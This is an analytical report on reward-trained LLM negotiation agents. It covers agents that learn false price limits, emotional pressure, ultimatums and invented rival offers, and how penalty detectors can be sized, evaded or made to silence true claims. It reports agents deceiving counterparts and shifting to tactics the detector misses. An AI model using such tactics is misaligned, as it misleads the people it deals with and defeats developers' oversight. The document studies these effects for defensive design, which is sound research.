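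Buyer training lowered the average price by about 45% of the surplus with either algorithm, GRPO or CISPO. The buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35. With GRPO, seller training raised the price by 35% of the surplus and lowered the seller's honesty score by 0.44. With CISPO, it raised the price by 47% of the surplus and lowered the score by 0.72. These figures come from the information condition in which each agent had trained, but prices moved the same way in the other conditions and for goods costing up to $10,000.

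The CISPO seller pushed so hard that its average price was slightly above the buyer's reservation price. An untrained model evidently can't always protect itself from this kind of pressure. The seller's aggression also lowered its deal rate by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller.

Before training, Qwen3-8B scored about 2 for honesty, well above the five models in the earlier comparison. Even the largest drop leaves it at roughly 1.3, close to where those models started. The comparison is loose because the settings differ, but it is a reason to test the untrained model as well as the payoff-trained one. If a stronger model already misleads people, payoff training may make it only slightly less honest.

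One side experiment suggests that some of the dishonesty was unnecessary for profit. In the main runs, the training program ranked 16 attempts at each scenario and learned from the ranks. When the researchers used raw payoffs instead, the CISPO buyer's honesty fell by only 0.18, half as much as before, while its price gain shrank from 0.46 to 0.40. If an agent can give up half of its dishonesty and keep most of its profit, a penalty might not have to be very large. The GRPO buyer's results support this idea less, because its honesty still fell by 0.30 without the ranking.

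In a further set of runs, a single model learned both roles by playing against itself, and it became much tougher as a seller than as a buyer. When the CISPO version played itself with the seller unaware of the buyer's limit, the seller gained 0.15 of the available surplus and the buyer lost 0.22. Their combined surplus fell from 0.90 to 0.83 of what was available because fewer talks ended in a deal.

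### Polite messages, extreme prices

None of this required rude or threatening language. In one scenario, a buyer and a seller haggled over a 5 kg bag of salt that the buyer could get elsewhere for $6.17 and the seller could sell elsewhere for $4.52. Two untrained copies of Qwen3-8B settled on $5.84 in the first round. After self-play training with CISPO, the seller wrote that it wanted "a fair price that benefits both parties" and asked for $7.00. The buyer offered $5.50 in equally friendly words. They agreed on $6.50 in the second round, 33 cents more than the buyer would have paid elsewhere.

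The judge gave this seller a 0 for honesty. The seller's opening message includes no claim about its costs or limit, so the judge may have been reacting to the price. The message also contains no threat or ultimatum for a detector to flag.

To test how much the messages mattered, Miceli-Barone and colleagues reran the trained agents without them, so that each side saw only the other's offers. The table shows how far the average price was above (+) or below (−) an even split, as a share of the surplus. Lower numbers favor the buyer.

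| Who has been trained | Who is unaware | With messages | Without messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Seller | +0.19 | +0.22 |
| Buyer, GRPO | Seller | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Buyer, CISPO | Seller | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Nobody | Buyer | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| Seller, GRPO | Buyer | +0.44 | +0.47 |
| Seller, CISPO | Buyer | +0.53 | +0.52 |

The paper concludes that buyer training exploits the messages while seller training relies on aggressive offers. The sellers' results support this, since both kept their high prices when they couldn't write messages. The buyers' results are more mixed. Without messages, the CISPO buyer lost its good price, but the GRPO buyer didn't. The CISPO buyer's lead over an untrained buyer fell from 0.40 of the surplus with messages to 0.23 when neither could write, so messages account for a little under half of its gain. Under full information, both trained buyers lost about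 a third of their lead when they couldn't write.

Without its messages, the CISPO seller's deal rate dropped from 76% to 30% in the condition it had trained for, and from 63% to 2.5% when the seller was the unaware side. Its offers determined its prices, but it needed the messages to get buyers to accept them. If the salt sale is typical, those messages reassured buyers rather than threatening them, so a penalty on threats would not apply to the messages.

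These numbers should be read with caution because each average comes from at most 80 negotiations and covers only those that ended in a deal. The agents had also trained with messages, so negotiating without them was unfamiliar. Qwen3-8B is small and trained without the step-by-step reasoning that larger models use before responding, so a more capable negotiator might gain more from sending messages.

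### How far the judging models agreed

The prices in this study are calculated with simple arithmetic, but the honesty scores depend on a judging model. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second judge, GLM 5.2 from the Chinese company Zhipu, rate all the conversations again. The two judges' average honesty scores put the sixteen experiments in almost the same order (a correlation of 0.98), so the finding that payoff training makes agents less honest doesn't depend on which of the two is used.

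The judges agreed much less about individual conversations. They gave sellers the same honesty score 76% of the time and buyers 70%. They had particular trouble distinguishing misleading from lying. In a sample of 640 conversations, GPT-5.2 gave the score for an outright lie in 3% of its seller ratings, GLM 5.2 in 13%, and a third judge, Claude Fable 5, in 25%. GPT-5.2 also seemed to rate itself leniently, scoring its own conduct as a seller about 0.3 points more honest than Fable did.

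One of the authors then rated 20 conversations without seeing the judges' scores. Most were chosen because the judges had disagreed about them, so low agreement was to be expected. The author's scores exactly matched Fable's 56% of the time, GLM's 44% and GPT-5.2's 27%. The author was stricter on average than all three judges.

These disagreements would cause more trouble in training than in a study, because a study can average over hundreds of conversations, while training penalizes each conversation individually. If a developer subtracted 0.3 for every outright lie, a seller would lose reward about eight times as often with Fable as the judge as with GPT-5.2, so the choice of judge would affect the strength of the penalty as much as the size of the deduction would.

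### A larger buyer and its hostile sellers

The cologne buyer that falsely called $30 its limit comes from a run with a larger model. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, a buyer with 30 billion parameters practised on 802 Amazon products. The seller was an untrained copy of the same model, and the software stopped it from selling below cost. Failing to agree scored 0, and offering more than the budget scored −1. Training ran for 60 iterations of 512 negotiations each, and the buyer's behaviour changed in four phases:

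1. **Iterations 0 to 12.** The buyer had been opening close to its full budget. It learned to open much lower.
2. **Iterations 12 to 20.** It opened so low that sellers walked away. The deal rate reached its lowest point, and the talks dragged on.
3. **Iterations 20 to 30.** It raised its opening offers a little, and deals recovered.
4. **Iterations 30 to 60.** It lowered its opening offers again, but this time about 90% of talks still ended in a deal.

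On products it hadn't seen before, the trained buyer captured 84% of the surplus in the deals it made, compared with 24% for the untrained model and 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

The paper credits the fourth phase to "advanced persuasion". This is plausible, because low opening offers had earlier caused deadlock and no longer did. But the paper supports it only with a set of curves and a sample transcript. It doesn't count tactics or test the buyer without messages. The buyer may instead have learned which sequence of prices this particular seller would accept. Its share fell to 41% when it faced GPT-5.4 as a seller, but GPT-5.4 got only 18% as a buyer against the same seller. So some of what the buyer learned, whether in its words or its offers, carries over to other opponents.

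The researchers also gave the seller three hostile personalities. The begging seller pleaded desperately for a higher price, and the unyielding seller refused almost every offer. The prompt told the insulting seller to use "insults, threats, and harsh language to intimidate the other player", so of these runs, this one comes closest to testing whether threats work.

| Seller | Trained buyer: deal rate | Trained buyer: share of surplus | Untrained buyer: deal rate | Untrained buyer: share of surplus |
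|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 92% | 84% | 73% | 24% |
| Begging | 77% | 70% | 59% | 15% |
| Insulting | 73% | 50% | 35% | 4% |
| Unyielding | 40% | 13% | 1% | 0% |

The trained buyer did better than the untrained one against every seller, but both did worse when the seller was hostile. Hostility helped the seller only against the trained buyer, according to a rough estimate that multiplies the deal rate by the seller's share of each deal. Against that buyer, insults and threats raised the seller's average take from 15% of the surplus to 37%. Against the untrained buyer, they reduced it from 56% to 34% because so many talks failed. Some of these talks failed because the buyer offered more than its budget, which ended the negotiation.

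But the unyielding seller, whose prompt said nothing about threats, took 35% from the trained buyer, so stubbornness alone could account for nearly all of the insulting seller's gain. This calculation is approximate because the published rewards in the hostile tests don't quite fit the published deal rates, and the insulting seller's prompt mixed threats with insults. Still, it shows how much a baseline can depend on the training partner. A seller trained against the untrained buyer would probably have learned to avoid this style, while one trained against the trained buyer might have adopted it.

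### Tears, deadlines and several buyers at once

An agent can also find ways to apply pressure without any change to its language model. In *EvoEmo*, Long, Xu and colleagues (2025) searched for the best sequence of emotions for a buyer to display. At each turn, the buyer received an instruction to feel one of seven emotional states, including anger, sadness and happiness. The search kept the sequences that saved the most money in the fewest turns, recombined them and tried again. Average savings rose from 11% after one round of search to 42% after five.

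The emotions that worked best depended on the model playing the seller. Sellers based on GPT-5-mini conceded more to anger and disgust, while those based on DeepSeek's model conceded more to sadness and fear. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly reacted to any fixed emotion. In one conversation, a buyer with a target price of $108 for a chandelier tearfully offered $60 and falsely claimed "It's all I can afford". It then said that paying $85 would mean skipping meals, but it ended up paying $100.

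Long and colleagues also describe sellers who invented scarcity or set deadlines. One warned, "If you cannot commit within the next 5 rounds, the price will increase." This is the most explicit threat quoted from any of these runs. Long and colleagues attribute such lines to their optimisation, but the search changed only the buyer's emotions, so the sellers' models could probably produce them from the start. The researchers propose redesigning the reward to explicitly penalise unethical tactics.

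Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found false limits again in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, where they trained a seller to bargain with three buyers at once, with too few messages to pursue them all. The seller first learned not to sell below cost, then to close more deals, and then to raise its prices. By the end of training, it captured 68% of the gap between its cost and the list price in the deals it made, up from about 7%. Part of that gain came from learning to find the buyer with the most money. In one sale, it opened by telling a buyer "I cannot go below $34.99" for an item that had cost it $18.75.

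### How much of the pressure lies in threats and ultimatums

The test without messages gives an upper limit on what a penalty on words could achieve. If an agent keeps its price advantage when it can't write, the advantage can't depend on threats, ultimatums or any other wording. Both trained sellers kept their advantage in the deals they closed, and one of the two trained buyers kept its advantage in the condition it had trained for. A little under half of the other buyer's advantage came from its messages, and that share includes the effect of any honest arguments in them.

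Among the verbal tactics, false limits are the easiest to find in the transcripts, and many of them are also ultimatums. How often ultimatums occur probably varies a lot with the task. Training made phrases such as "final offer" common in the Craigslist-style sales of *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, while the trained seller in the salt sale opened with pleasantries. Untrained models also make ultimatums. A GPT-5.2 buyer in the Edinburgh experiments offered 90 cents for some salt, said it would otherwise "just buy from the market", and offered $1.20 in the next round.

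None of the printed conversations from the Edinburgh experiments or the 30-billion-parameter buyer contains a threat of harm beyond the loss of the deal, but these agents could do nothing worse than refuse to trade. The runs provide no evidence about how an agent would behave if it could also post reviews, report the other party to a regulator or cancel future orders.

A penalty on threats would probably remove very little from the behavior of an agent that only haggles over prices. A penalty on ultimatums would remove more, although some of the ultimatums it removed would be true. Comparing claimed limits with real ones would catch the false limits in the bread, cologne and multi-buyer sales but miss feigned interest, friendly reassurance and most appeals to pity. No penalty on wording would apply to low opening offers or a refusal to move, and most people would regard these as ordinary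 bargaining anyway.

Before building a detector, a developer can check how much an agent relies on words and how much on offers by removing its messages. This requires no new training, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues did it for Qwen3-8B and its six trained versions in about two hours on eight consumer graphics cards.

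## Writing the penalty and setting its size

A penalty works only if using the tactic costs the agent more than it earns. Suppose a tactic raises the agent's payoff by g compared with plain bargaining, the detector catches it with probability q, and each catch costs λ. Using the tactic then costs qλ on average, so it stops paying once

qλ > g

In the rice sale, a threat raised the price from $1.50 to $1.80, so g is 0.30 of the surplus. The penalty has to exceed 0.33 if the detector catches nine threats in ten, and 0.60 if it catches half.

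Training favours whatever scores highest, so the agent returns to plain bargaining only if no unpenalised tactic scores better. If the best substitute gains s over plain bargaining, the agent drops the penalised tactic as soon as qλ exceeds g − s, which can be much smaller than g. The rice seller also gets $1.80 by inventing a rival customer, so even a tiny penalty on threats makes it switch to that tactic. If threats vanish under a penalty well below g/q, the agent has probably found another tactic that works almost as well.

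### What ultimatums earned in a contract game

A developer needs an estimate of g to use the inequality. Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026), in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, recorded which negotiating tactics were associated with good results in a board game played by two copies of the same language model. Each player crosses a grid of red and blue squares and gives up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they may need each other's help. A player that reaches the far corner scores 20 points plus 5 for each chip it has left, and a player that gets stuck scores nothing. In one version of the game, the players first negotiate a contract that fixes how many points, from 0 to 20, each will hand over if it reaches the far corner.

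On the boards that Wyse and colleagues call asymmetric, only the red player can finish alone. On mutually dependent boards, neither player can. Another model, GPT-5-mini, sorted the negotiation messages into ten tactics. Red players who made take-it-or-leave-it offers on asymmetric boards negotiated contracts worth 7.4 net points on average (points they were promised minus points they owed). Players who used deadline pressure netted 1.3 points on mutually dependent boards, but on asymmetric boards the tactic usually went with a net loss.

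Suppose for now that these figures are gains over plain bargaining and that a detector catches each tactic 80% of the time. A penalty above 9.25 points would then make ultimatums worse than plain bargaining, and a penalty above 1.63 would do the same for deadline pressure. The table shows the player's best choice at three penalty sizes, with its expected score in brackets. The third column adds a hypothetical substitute tactic that is worth 5 points and is never detected.

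| Penalty | Stronger player, no substitute | Stronger player, with substitute | Equally dependent players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ultimatum (6.6) | Ultimatum (6.6) | Deadline pressure (0.5) |
| 5 | Ultimatum (3.4) | Substitute (5.0) | Plain bargaining (0) |
| 10 | Plain bargaining (0) | Substitute (5.0) | Plain bargaining (0) |

In this game, a plausible substitute is telling the other player that they need the deal more. The four non-Meta models already argued this way in 54% of contracts, compared with 17.5% for Meta's two models. On an asymmetric board the argument is also true, so a penalty on falsehoods wouldn't apply to it either.

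The row for a penalty of 5 shows that this size ends deadline pressure between equals but, without a substitute, leaves ultimatums profitable for the player with the most power. Instead of using one size everywhere, a developer who knows both sides' outside options could set a larger penalty where one side is much stronger.

All of this treats the published figures as gains from the tactics, but they are only associations. Nobody assigned the tactics at random, and a red player on an asymmetric board has a strong position whatever it says. In a separate comparison, which averaged over all tactics, GPT-4.1 in that position netted 12.9 points when the players could see each other's chips and positions, and 5.1 when they couldn't. Information alone made a difference of 7.8 points, which is more than the whole figure for ultimatums, and the 12.9 points is higher than the average for ultimatums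 across the six models. The true gain from an ultimatum could be well below 7.4 points, or negative.

The labels also overlap. The printed example of deadline pressure begins "My Final Offer" and adds that the speaker will otherwise proceed alone, so it is also an ultimatum.

A developer can get a better estimate from the unpenalised agent. The developer stops a practice negotiation just before the agent makes a threat, then runs the rest many times with the threat and many times with a message that makes the same demand without the threat. The average difference in payoff is g for that situation and counterpart.

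### The fruit seller that stopped saying "the best"

Liao and colleagues set a penalty large enough to satisfy the inequality, and it removed nearly all the lies it targeted and nearly all the true statements of the same form.

The buyer and seller agents were built from T5, a small language model, and first trained to imitate 4,232 conversations between people at a simulated fruit stall. The buyer is given a preference score for each fruit (apples, bananas and oranges), and the seller is given each fruit's quality and profit. The buyer's satisfaction with a fruit is the buyer's preference score for it multiplied by its quality. The seller's score for a sale is that satisfaction plus the profit, because a satisfied customer may come back. In 76% of the conversations the same fruit was best for both sides, so the seller could often be honest without lowering its score.

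The two models then practised on each other with reinforcement learning. An agent received 1 if the buyer chose the fruit that was best for that agent, 0 if the buyer chose another fruit, and −1 if the buyer chose nothing. Without any penalty, training raised the share of conversations in which the seller sold its best fruit from 59% to 74%, compared with 66% for human sellers.

For the penalised version, a simple program searched the seller's messages for claims that a fruit was "the best" or "the worst" and compared them with the quality table. A seller lost 2 points per conversation if it made any false claims, regardless of how many. A seller that lied and made its ideal sale therefore scored −1, the same as a seller that sold nothing. A lie would usually gain at most 1 point, by turning a mediocre sale into an ideal one, and the program caught every false claim that used the phrasings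 it searched for, so the deduction was about twice as large as it needed to be.

Liao and colleagues tested ten checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, on 423 conversations each. Detected falsehoods ranged from 6 to 41 per checkpoint without the deduction, and from 0 to 1 with it. But with the deduction, the seller also almost stopped calling anything the best or the worst, and it made no such claim at eight of the ten checkpoints.

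The first of two attempted repairs reduced the deduction to 1, and the second kept it at 2 but added a bonus of 0.5 for using the expressions. The table gives the average number of claims per 423 conversations, calculated from the published counts, which appear to list false claims and all matching claims.

| Seller | False claims | True claims | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 18 | 40 | 31% |
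| Imitation only | 32 | 50 | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning, no deduction | 13.1 | 27.8 | 32% |
| Deduction of 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% |
| Deduction of 2, bonus of 0.5 | 3.2 | 7.6 | 30% |
| Deduction of 1 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 26% |

Both repairs gave unstable results. With the bonus, one checkpoint made 37 claims, 11 of them false, while the checkpoint just before it made none. With the smaller deduction, six checkpoints made no claims and another made 23, 8 of them false. On average, the repairs changed how often the seller made claims much more than how truthful the claims were, since roughly three in ten were still false. The best checkpoint made six claims, all true. At that average rate, six true claims in a row would happen by luck about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the seller had learned to check.

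The first three rows also cast doubt on whether the payoff caused the lies, because at nine of the ten checkpoints the seller trained on payoff alone told fewer detected lies than the model trained only to imitate people.

The detector searched only for "best" and "worst", so a seller could make false claims in other words without penalty. In one conversation from a run without the penalty, the seller said of its oranges that "they are fresher than the apples". That was true, but the detector would have missed it even if it had been false. It would also have missed "freshest", which a seller in another run used. Liao and colleagues noticed that reinforcement learning taught the models to compare goods, so a penalised seller could easily have moved its false claims into comparatives, but they didn't count false comparatives.

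Liao and colleagues did not publish sales results for the penalised sellers, so the effect of the lost claims on sales is unknown. Their released code includes a separate training script for the penalised seller but no sales figures.

### Why an accurate detector still silenced true claims

False alarms can't explain the fruit seller's over-suppression, because true claims cost it nothing. The trouble must have arisen in how the seller learned.

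A seller that says "the best" without consulting the quality table is wrong about a third of the time. With a deduction of 2 for each false claim, the phrase lowers its reward by an average of about 0.64 per use. The seller could avoid the deductions by learning to say the phrase only when the quality figures support it, but dropping the phrase is quicker. After that, it gets no more examples of when the phrase would have been true.

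The same arithmetic may explain part of the instability. With a deduction of 1, careless use of the phrase lowers the reward by about 0.32. With the bonus, if false claims also receive the 0.5, careless use lowers the reward by only about 0.14, and raises it once fewer than a quarter of the claims are false. A small change in the seller's accuracy could therefore reverse the direction of training. Liao and colleagues say the reasons for the instability are poorly understood. Their test method probably also exaggerated the swings, because it always selected the most probable next word, so a phrase that slipped from first to second place would disappear completely.

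Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, found a similar silence in a quiz and could trace its cause. Their models received 1 for a correct answer, lost λ for a wrong one, and scored 0 for declining to answer. A model that is right with probability p gains on average by answering when p − (1 − p)λ > 0, or equivalently when p > λ/(1 + λ). It should therefore answer if it is more than 50% likely to be right at λ = 1, or more than 82% likely at λ = 4.5.

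Che and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on a mixture of easy and hard trivia questions. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering a set of 500 easy questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less. When the researchers forced it to answer those questions, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000, so errors on the hard questions had taught the model not to answer the easy ones.

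The KL penalty, which is meant to keep a model near its starting behaviour, didn't prevent this. If a is the probability of answering, both the push from the reward and the pull from the KL penalty contain the factor a(1 − a). This factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 but only about 0.008 at a = 0.008, roughly thirty times smaller, so the pull back towards answering is weak once the model has almost stopped. In the only run with a larger model, which had 7 billion parameters, the model stayed almost silent for about 6,000 steps before it started answering again.

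The average reward rose throughout the collapse, because a model that declines everything scores 0 and a model that often answers wrongly scores less than 0. A developer who watched only the reward curve would have thought training was going well.

In this quiz, the model's first word determines whether it answers, and Che and colleagues chose the questions so that answering all of them would lose points. A negotiator makes no such choice at the start, and it can drop one phrase and keep bargaining. But a phrase such as "my final offer" appears in both true and false statements, so penalties on the false ones could suppress the true ones in the same way.

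A bonus for behaviour that a penalty has suppressed can make that behaviour too frequent. *TruthRL* (2025) compares rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 for declining to answer a question. The deduction led to more invented answers, the bonus led the model to decline too often, and the neutral reward gave the best balance. Similarly, a bonus for every final offer, whether or not it is really final, would give a negotiator a reason to make final offers that serve no purpose.

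### A floor and a ceiling on the pay for honesty

In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tried several reward sizes on the same task and found that honesty requires a minimum reward, but that too large a reward creates a new kind of error. Their main practical example is a model that has to decide whether a short Python program is correct; the study is not about negotiation.

The model can answer "buggy" and supply an input on which the program fails, which a checker can confirm. It can also answer "correct", which no test can confirm. The reward is r for a confirmed bug and b for any answer of "correct", so a model that bluffs by calling a buggy program "correct" always receives b. If the model finds a valid failing input with probability p, its average reward for honesty is pr. The model should therefore stay honest when pr > b. This is the same kind of comparison as qλ > g,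 except that the uncertainty is over whether an honest act succeeds rather than whether the detector catches a forbidden one.

One of the two models, a 3-billion-parameter coding model, found a valid input 73.5% of the time before this training. With b at 0.3, r had to be above about 0.41. The table shows what the model did after 100 training steps at different ratios.

| pr/b | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called correct |
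|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 3, the model appears very honest about buggy programs, but it now calls more than half of the correct programs buggy. The other model called 52% of correct programs correct at that ratio, down from 74% before training. Someone who measured only how many bluffs the penalty or reward had removed would have picked 3 as the best setting.

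The cause is again that training on one case affects others. When training makes the answer "buggy" more likely for one program, it becomes more likely for nearly all of them. Training on correct programs has the opposite effect, because calling them buggy earns nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov measured how strongly the two groups of programs affect each other and predicted that the effect of the buggy programs would be the stronger one above a ratio of about 2.2, which fits the results at 2 and 3. When they trained on buggy programs alone, at a ratio of only 1.25, the model called every correct program buggy within 30 steps.

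For a negotiation agent, the equivalent precaution is to include many practice scenarios in which a true final offer or an honest warning earns money. These scenarios counteract the penalty's tendency to spread to honest statements. A training set made up only of situations that tempt the agent to threaten would not do this.

The run at 1.25 also shows why early results can mislead. The share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell to 0% by step 30 and recovered to only 39% by step 100. It fell because the correct programs at first taught the model to call every program correct. A developer who stopped at step 30 would have concluded that honest answers needed a much larger reward.

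Bottman and Oblomkov had more runs of a logic puzzle, which let them test just below the threshold. In five of nine runs there, the model recovered and ended up honest, because practice improved its honest answers until they earned more reward than bluffing. Nine matching runs rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Every model in those runs ended up bluffing, because better answers didn't earn more reward.

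This suggests that g isn't fixed either. If an agent learns to argue more effectively, threats gain it less over plain bargaining, and a smaller penalty is enough to prevent them. Bottman and Oblomkov used this effect in a schedule that gives a large reward for checked answers at first and then reduces it. On the harder version of the puzzle, a model trained this way stayed at least 67% honest in three runs at the lower reward. A model trained at the lower reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%.

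A negotiation version would begin with a large penalty and reduce it once the agent gets good prices without threats. But the initial penalty might cause the silence that Che and colleagues found, so it would have to stay below the level at which honest warnings start to disappear. Neither that level nor the 2.2 from the code task applies across settings. The experiments used a one-word verdict and models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, and each code setting was run only once.

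### Penalty sizes that spare honest warnings

For threats, the detector's own mistakes narrow the range further. Suppose it flags an honest warning with probability f, and the warning is worth h to the agent. For the rice seller's remark that it could sell elsewhere, h is 0.20 of the surplus. Leaving aside the imaginary customer, the seller prefers an honest warning to a threat when

λ > g / (q − f)

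and prefers an honest warning to saying nothing when

λ < h / f

The table works this out for a detector that catches 90% of threats.

| Penalty | Detector flags 20% of honest warnings | Detector flags 50% of honest warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Threat | Threat |
| 0.5 | Honest warning | Threat |
| 1.2 | Silence | Silence |

With the better detector, any penalty between 0.43 and 1.0 gives the result the developer wants. No penalty works with the worse detector, because the seller goes straight from threats to silence as the penalty grows. A workable size exists only if f/q is less than h/(g + h), which is 0.40 here, so the detector has to flag honest warnings less than 40% as often as it flags threats. Otherwise, changing λ won't help, and the developer has to improve the detector or penalize a tactic that is easier to identify.

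This calculation assumes that the agent weighs each option correctly. The fruit seller and the quiz show that a model in training can say nothing even when honesty would earn more reward, so it makes sense to start near the lower end of the range. The estimates of g and h will also differ between goods and counterparts, so a wide range is safer than a narrow one.

### How the training program changes the number

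The penalty a developer writes may differ from the one used to train the agent. GRPO, one of the algorithms that Miceli-Barone and colleagues used, compares a group of attempts at the same scenario. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and, in its standard form, divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards vary.

Che and colleagues show that when a penalized event is rare, dividing by the group's standard deviation can cancel the effect of the penalty's size. If one attempt in a group of G scores differently and the rest score the same, that attempt always ends up √(G − 1) standard deviations from the average. In a group of 16, this is 3.87 whether the penalty is 0.3 or 30. In the quiz, a penalty of 4.5 should make a model answer only if it is at least 82% sure, but once answers became rare, the division lowered this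 threshold to 50%.

Prices vary between negotiations, so the size of a penalty on threats would still have some effect on training. Suppose that in a group of 16 rice sales, eight earn the seller 0.40 and eight earn 0.60, and one of the 0.60 sales includes a threat that the detector catches. The table shows how strongly GRPO would push towards (+) or away from (−) each kind of conversation.

| Penalty | Sale with the threat | Other sales at 0.60 | Sales at 0.40 |
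|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.69 | +1.11 | −0.76 |
| 3 | −3.84 | +0.41 | +0.12 |

Making the penalty ten times as large makes the push against the threat only 2.3 times as strong. It also reduces how much more strongly training favors a good price than a bad one, from 1.86 to 0.28, and training now encourages the bad price too. An oversized penalty can therefore make the agent a worse bargainer even if it never suppresses honest statements. If the agent learns from ranks, as in Miceli-Barone and colleagues' main runs, the penalty's size has no further effect once it puts the flagged conversation in last place.

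The simplest remedy is to subtract the average without dividing by the standard deviation, as Bottman and Oblomkov did. They also describe another team that avoided the problem by adding its adjustment for declined answers after the division. A developer who keeps the standard form should choose λ by testing several values, since g/q no longer gives a reliable figure.

The penalty's effect also depends on which words it applies to. Liao and colleagues gave every word in a conversation the same final reward, so a false claim about apples also lowered the reward for a true claim about oranges made a moment earlier. Applying the penalty only to the flagged message would probably preserve more of the true claims.

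Their deduction applied once per conversation, so false claims after the first carried no further penalty. Penalizing every flagged message fixes this, but penalties from the detector's false alarms then add up in long negotiations. At a false-alarm rate of 2% per message, an agent that sends six harmless messages can expect 0.12 penalties, and one that sends twenty can expect 0.40. This would give the agent a reason to settle early or say less.

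The penalty should also apply whether or not the talks end in a deal. If it applied only to completed deals, a seller that had already made a threat would do better by walking away from any deal worth less than the penalty.

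## Testing whether the agent has moved to another tactic

Suppose a detector found threats in 20% of the rice seller's practice negotiations before training with a penalty and in 1% afterward, but the seller's average price hasn't changed. The seller may have learned to argue better, or it may be getting the same money through a tactic that the penalty doesn't cover, and its training reward would look the same either way.

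If the penalised agent makes fewer threats than the payoff-trained baseline but uses another tactic with a similar effect more often, the penalty probably caused the shift. Checking only the penalised agent for the other tactic proves little, because unpenalised models use it too. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of the two agents for threats or ultimatums. Liao and colleagues didn't count the false comparatives that their fruit sellers could have used. The best evidence of a shift comes from the board game Diplomacy, where the programs faced constraints other than a reward penalty.

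### Five likely substitutes

| Substitute | Example from the rice seller | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Invented outside option | "Another customer has just offered me $1.80." | Compare the claim with the offers in the simulation |
| False deadline | "This price ends in two minutes." | Let the deadline pass and see whether the seller still accepts the price |
| Repeated identical offer | $1.80, then $1.80, then $1.80 | Calculate the concession rate from the log of offers |
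| Threat phrased as a warning | "People who haggle like this tend to find that the other stalls won't serve them." | Check whether the seller would cause the harm and whether it would gain by doing so |
| Silent walkout | Leaves after an offer of $1.50 without a word | Compare the refused offer with the seller's outside option of $1 |

Long and colleagues argue that agents learn psychological pressure and mild deception particularly easily through optimisation. If so, an agent penalised for making threats is more likely to start bluffing than arguing well. Their experiment included no such penalty, so it didn't test this.

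Invented offers and false deadlines are the easiest tactics to test for because the simulation records which offers and deadlines are real. Some practice scenarios need to include real rival offers and real deadlines, though. Otherwise, every mention of one is false, and a developer can't tell whether an agent has only stopped lying or would also keep quiet about a real offer.

The threat in the fourth row reads like friendly advice, and a detector trained on blunt threats may well miss it. A judging model can check the conversation for signs that the seller itself would turn the stallholders against the buyer. The simulation's payoffs then show whether the seller would have any reason to do so after the buyer refused, which distinguishes a warning from a threat.

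For repeated offers, the concession rate is a safer measure than a more elaborate one in Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), *LLM Rationalis?*, a comparison of people and language models bargaining over a house. They fit a curve to each side's offers,

y = d + b tanh(ax − c)

where x is the round, y is the offer, b is half of the total movement and a is the pace of the concessions. Their rigidity index is 1 − 1.32/(|a|T), where T is the number of rounds, and it approaches 1 when an agent makes all of its concessions in one short burst. But if an agent never moves, b is zero and every value of a fits equally well, so the index is meaningless for exactly the behaviour in the table. Their GPT-4.1-mini buyer seems to illustrate the problem. Its offers centred on $225,000, which was the seller's limit, and its typical deal was also $225,000. It apparently gave up almost nothing, yet it scored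 0.008, close to the least rigid score possible. The concession rate for such a buyer is simply zero.

Refusing to move and walking out are often legitimate, so the developer should check whether the agent does either more than the payoff-trained agent does. The tests also have to cover agents' actions, not only their messages. *Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the models that used coercion made explicit threats, which suggests that some applied pressure through actions, with few or no threats in words.

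### How often untrained models use these tactics

In the house sale, the buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller could accept as little as $225,000. Shah and colleagues ran 100 negotiations for each of four OpenAI models, with the same model on both sides, and compared them with negotiations between people. GPT-o4-mini invented an outside option in 7% of negotiations, GPT-4.1-nano in 5% and people in 3%. With 100 negotiations per model, a measured rate of 7% could reflect a true rate of about 3% to 14%, so the gap between models and people may be chance.

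Invented outside options became more common when the researchers removed the description of the house and the prices of similar homes. A model with no facts to argue from may be more likely to make some up. If so, a training environment with little except prices will encourage bluffing, and a penalty on threats will encourage it further.

Untrained models also call offers final when they aren't. *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a study of how information affects bargaining between language models, reports final offers in 17 of 30 negotiations when the agents had full information and in 5 of 30 when their information was coarser. An agent also increased a demand in 13 of those 17 negotiations and in 2 of those 5. In another negotiation, the buyer repeated a false claim about the seller's cost when explaining its decision, even though the true cost of 22.4 was below all three of the buyer's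 offers.

These results show only that the substitute tactics exist and that some counterparts believe them. No penalty was involved, so the results can't show that a penalty makes the tactics more common. A developer can still use the 7% rate of invented outside options as a baseline for planning a test. The developer would need about 300 negotiations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 14%. With only 100 per agent, the test would miss that rise more often than not.

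### Agents that tuned when to break an agreement

Diplomacy has seven players who compete for territory on a map of Europe, and nothing forces them to keep the agreements they make before each move. *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles et al., 2022) studies programs that negotiate by exchanging formal contracts instead of sentences. In some games a contract is a promise not to attack each other in the next turn, and in others it fixes the exact moves of both sides.

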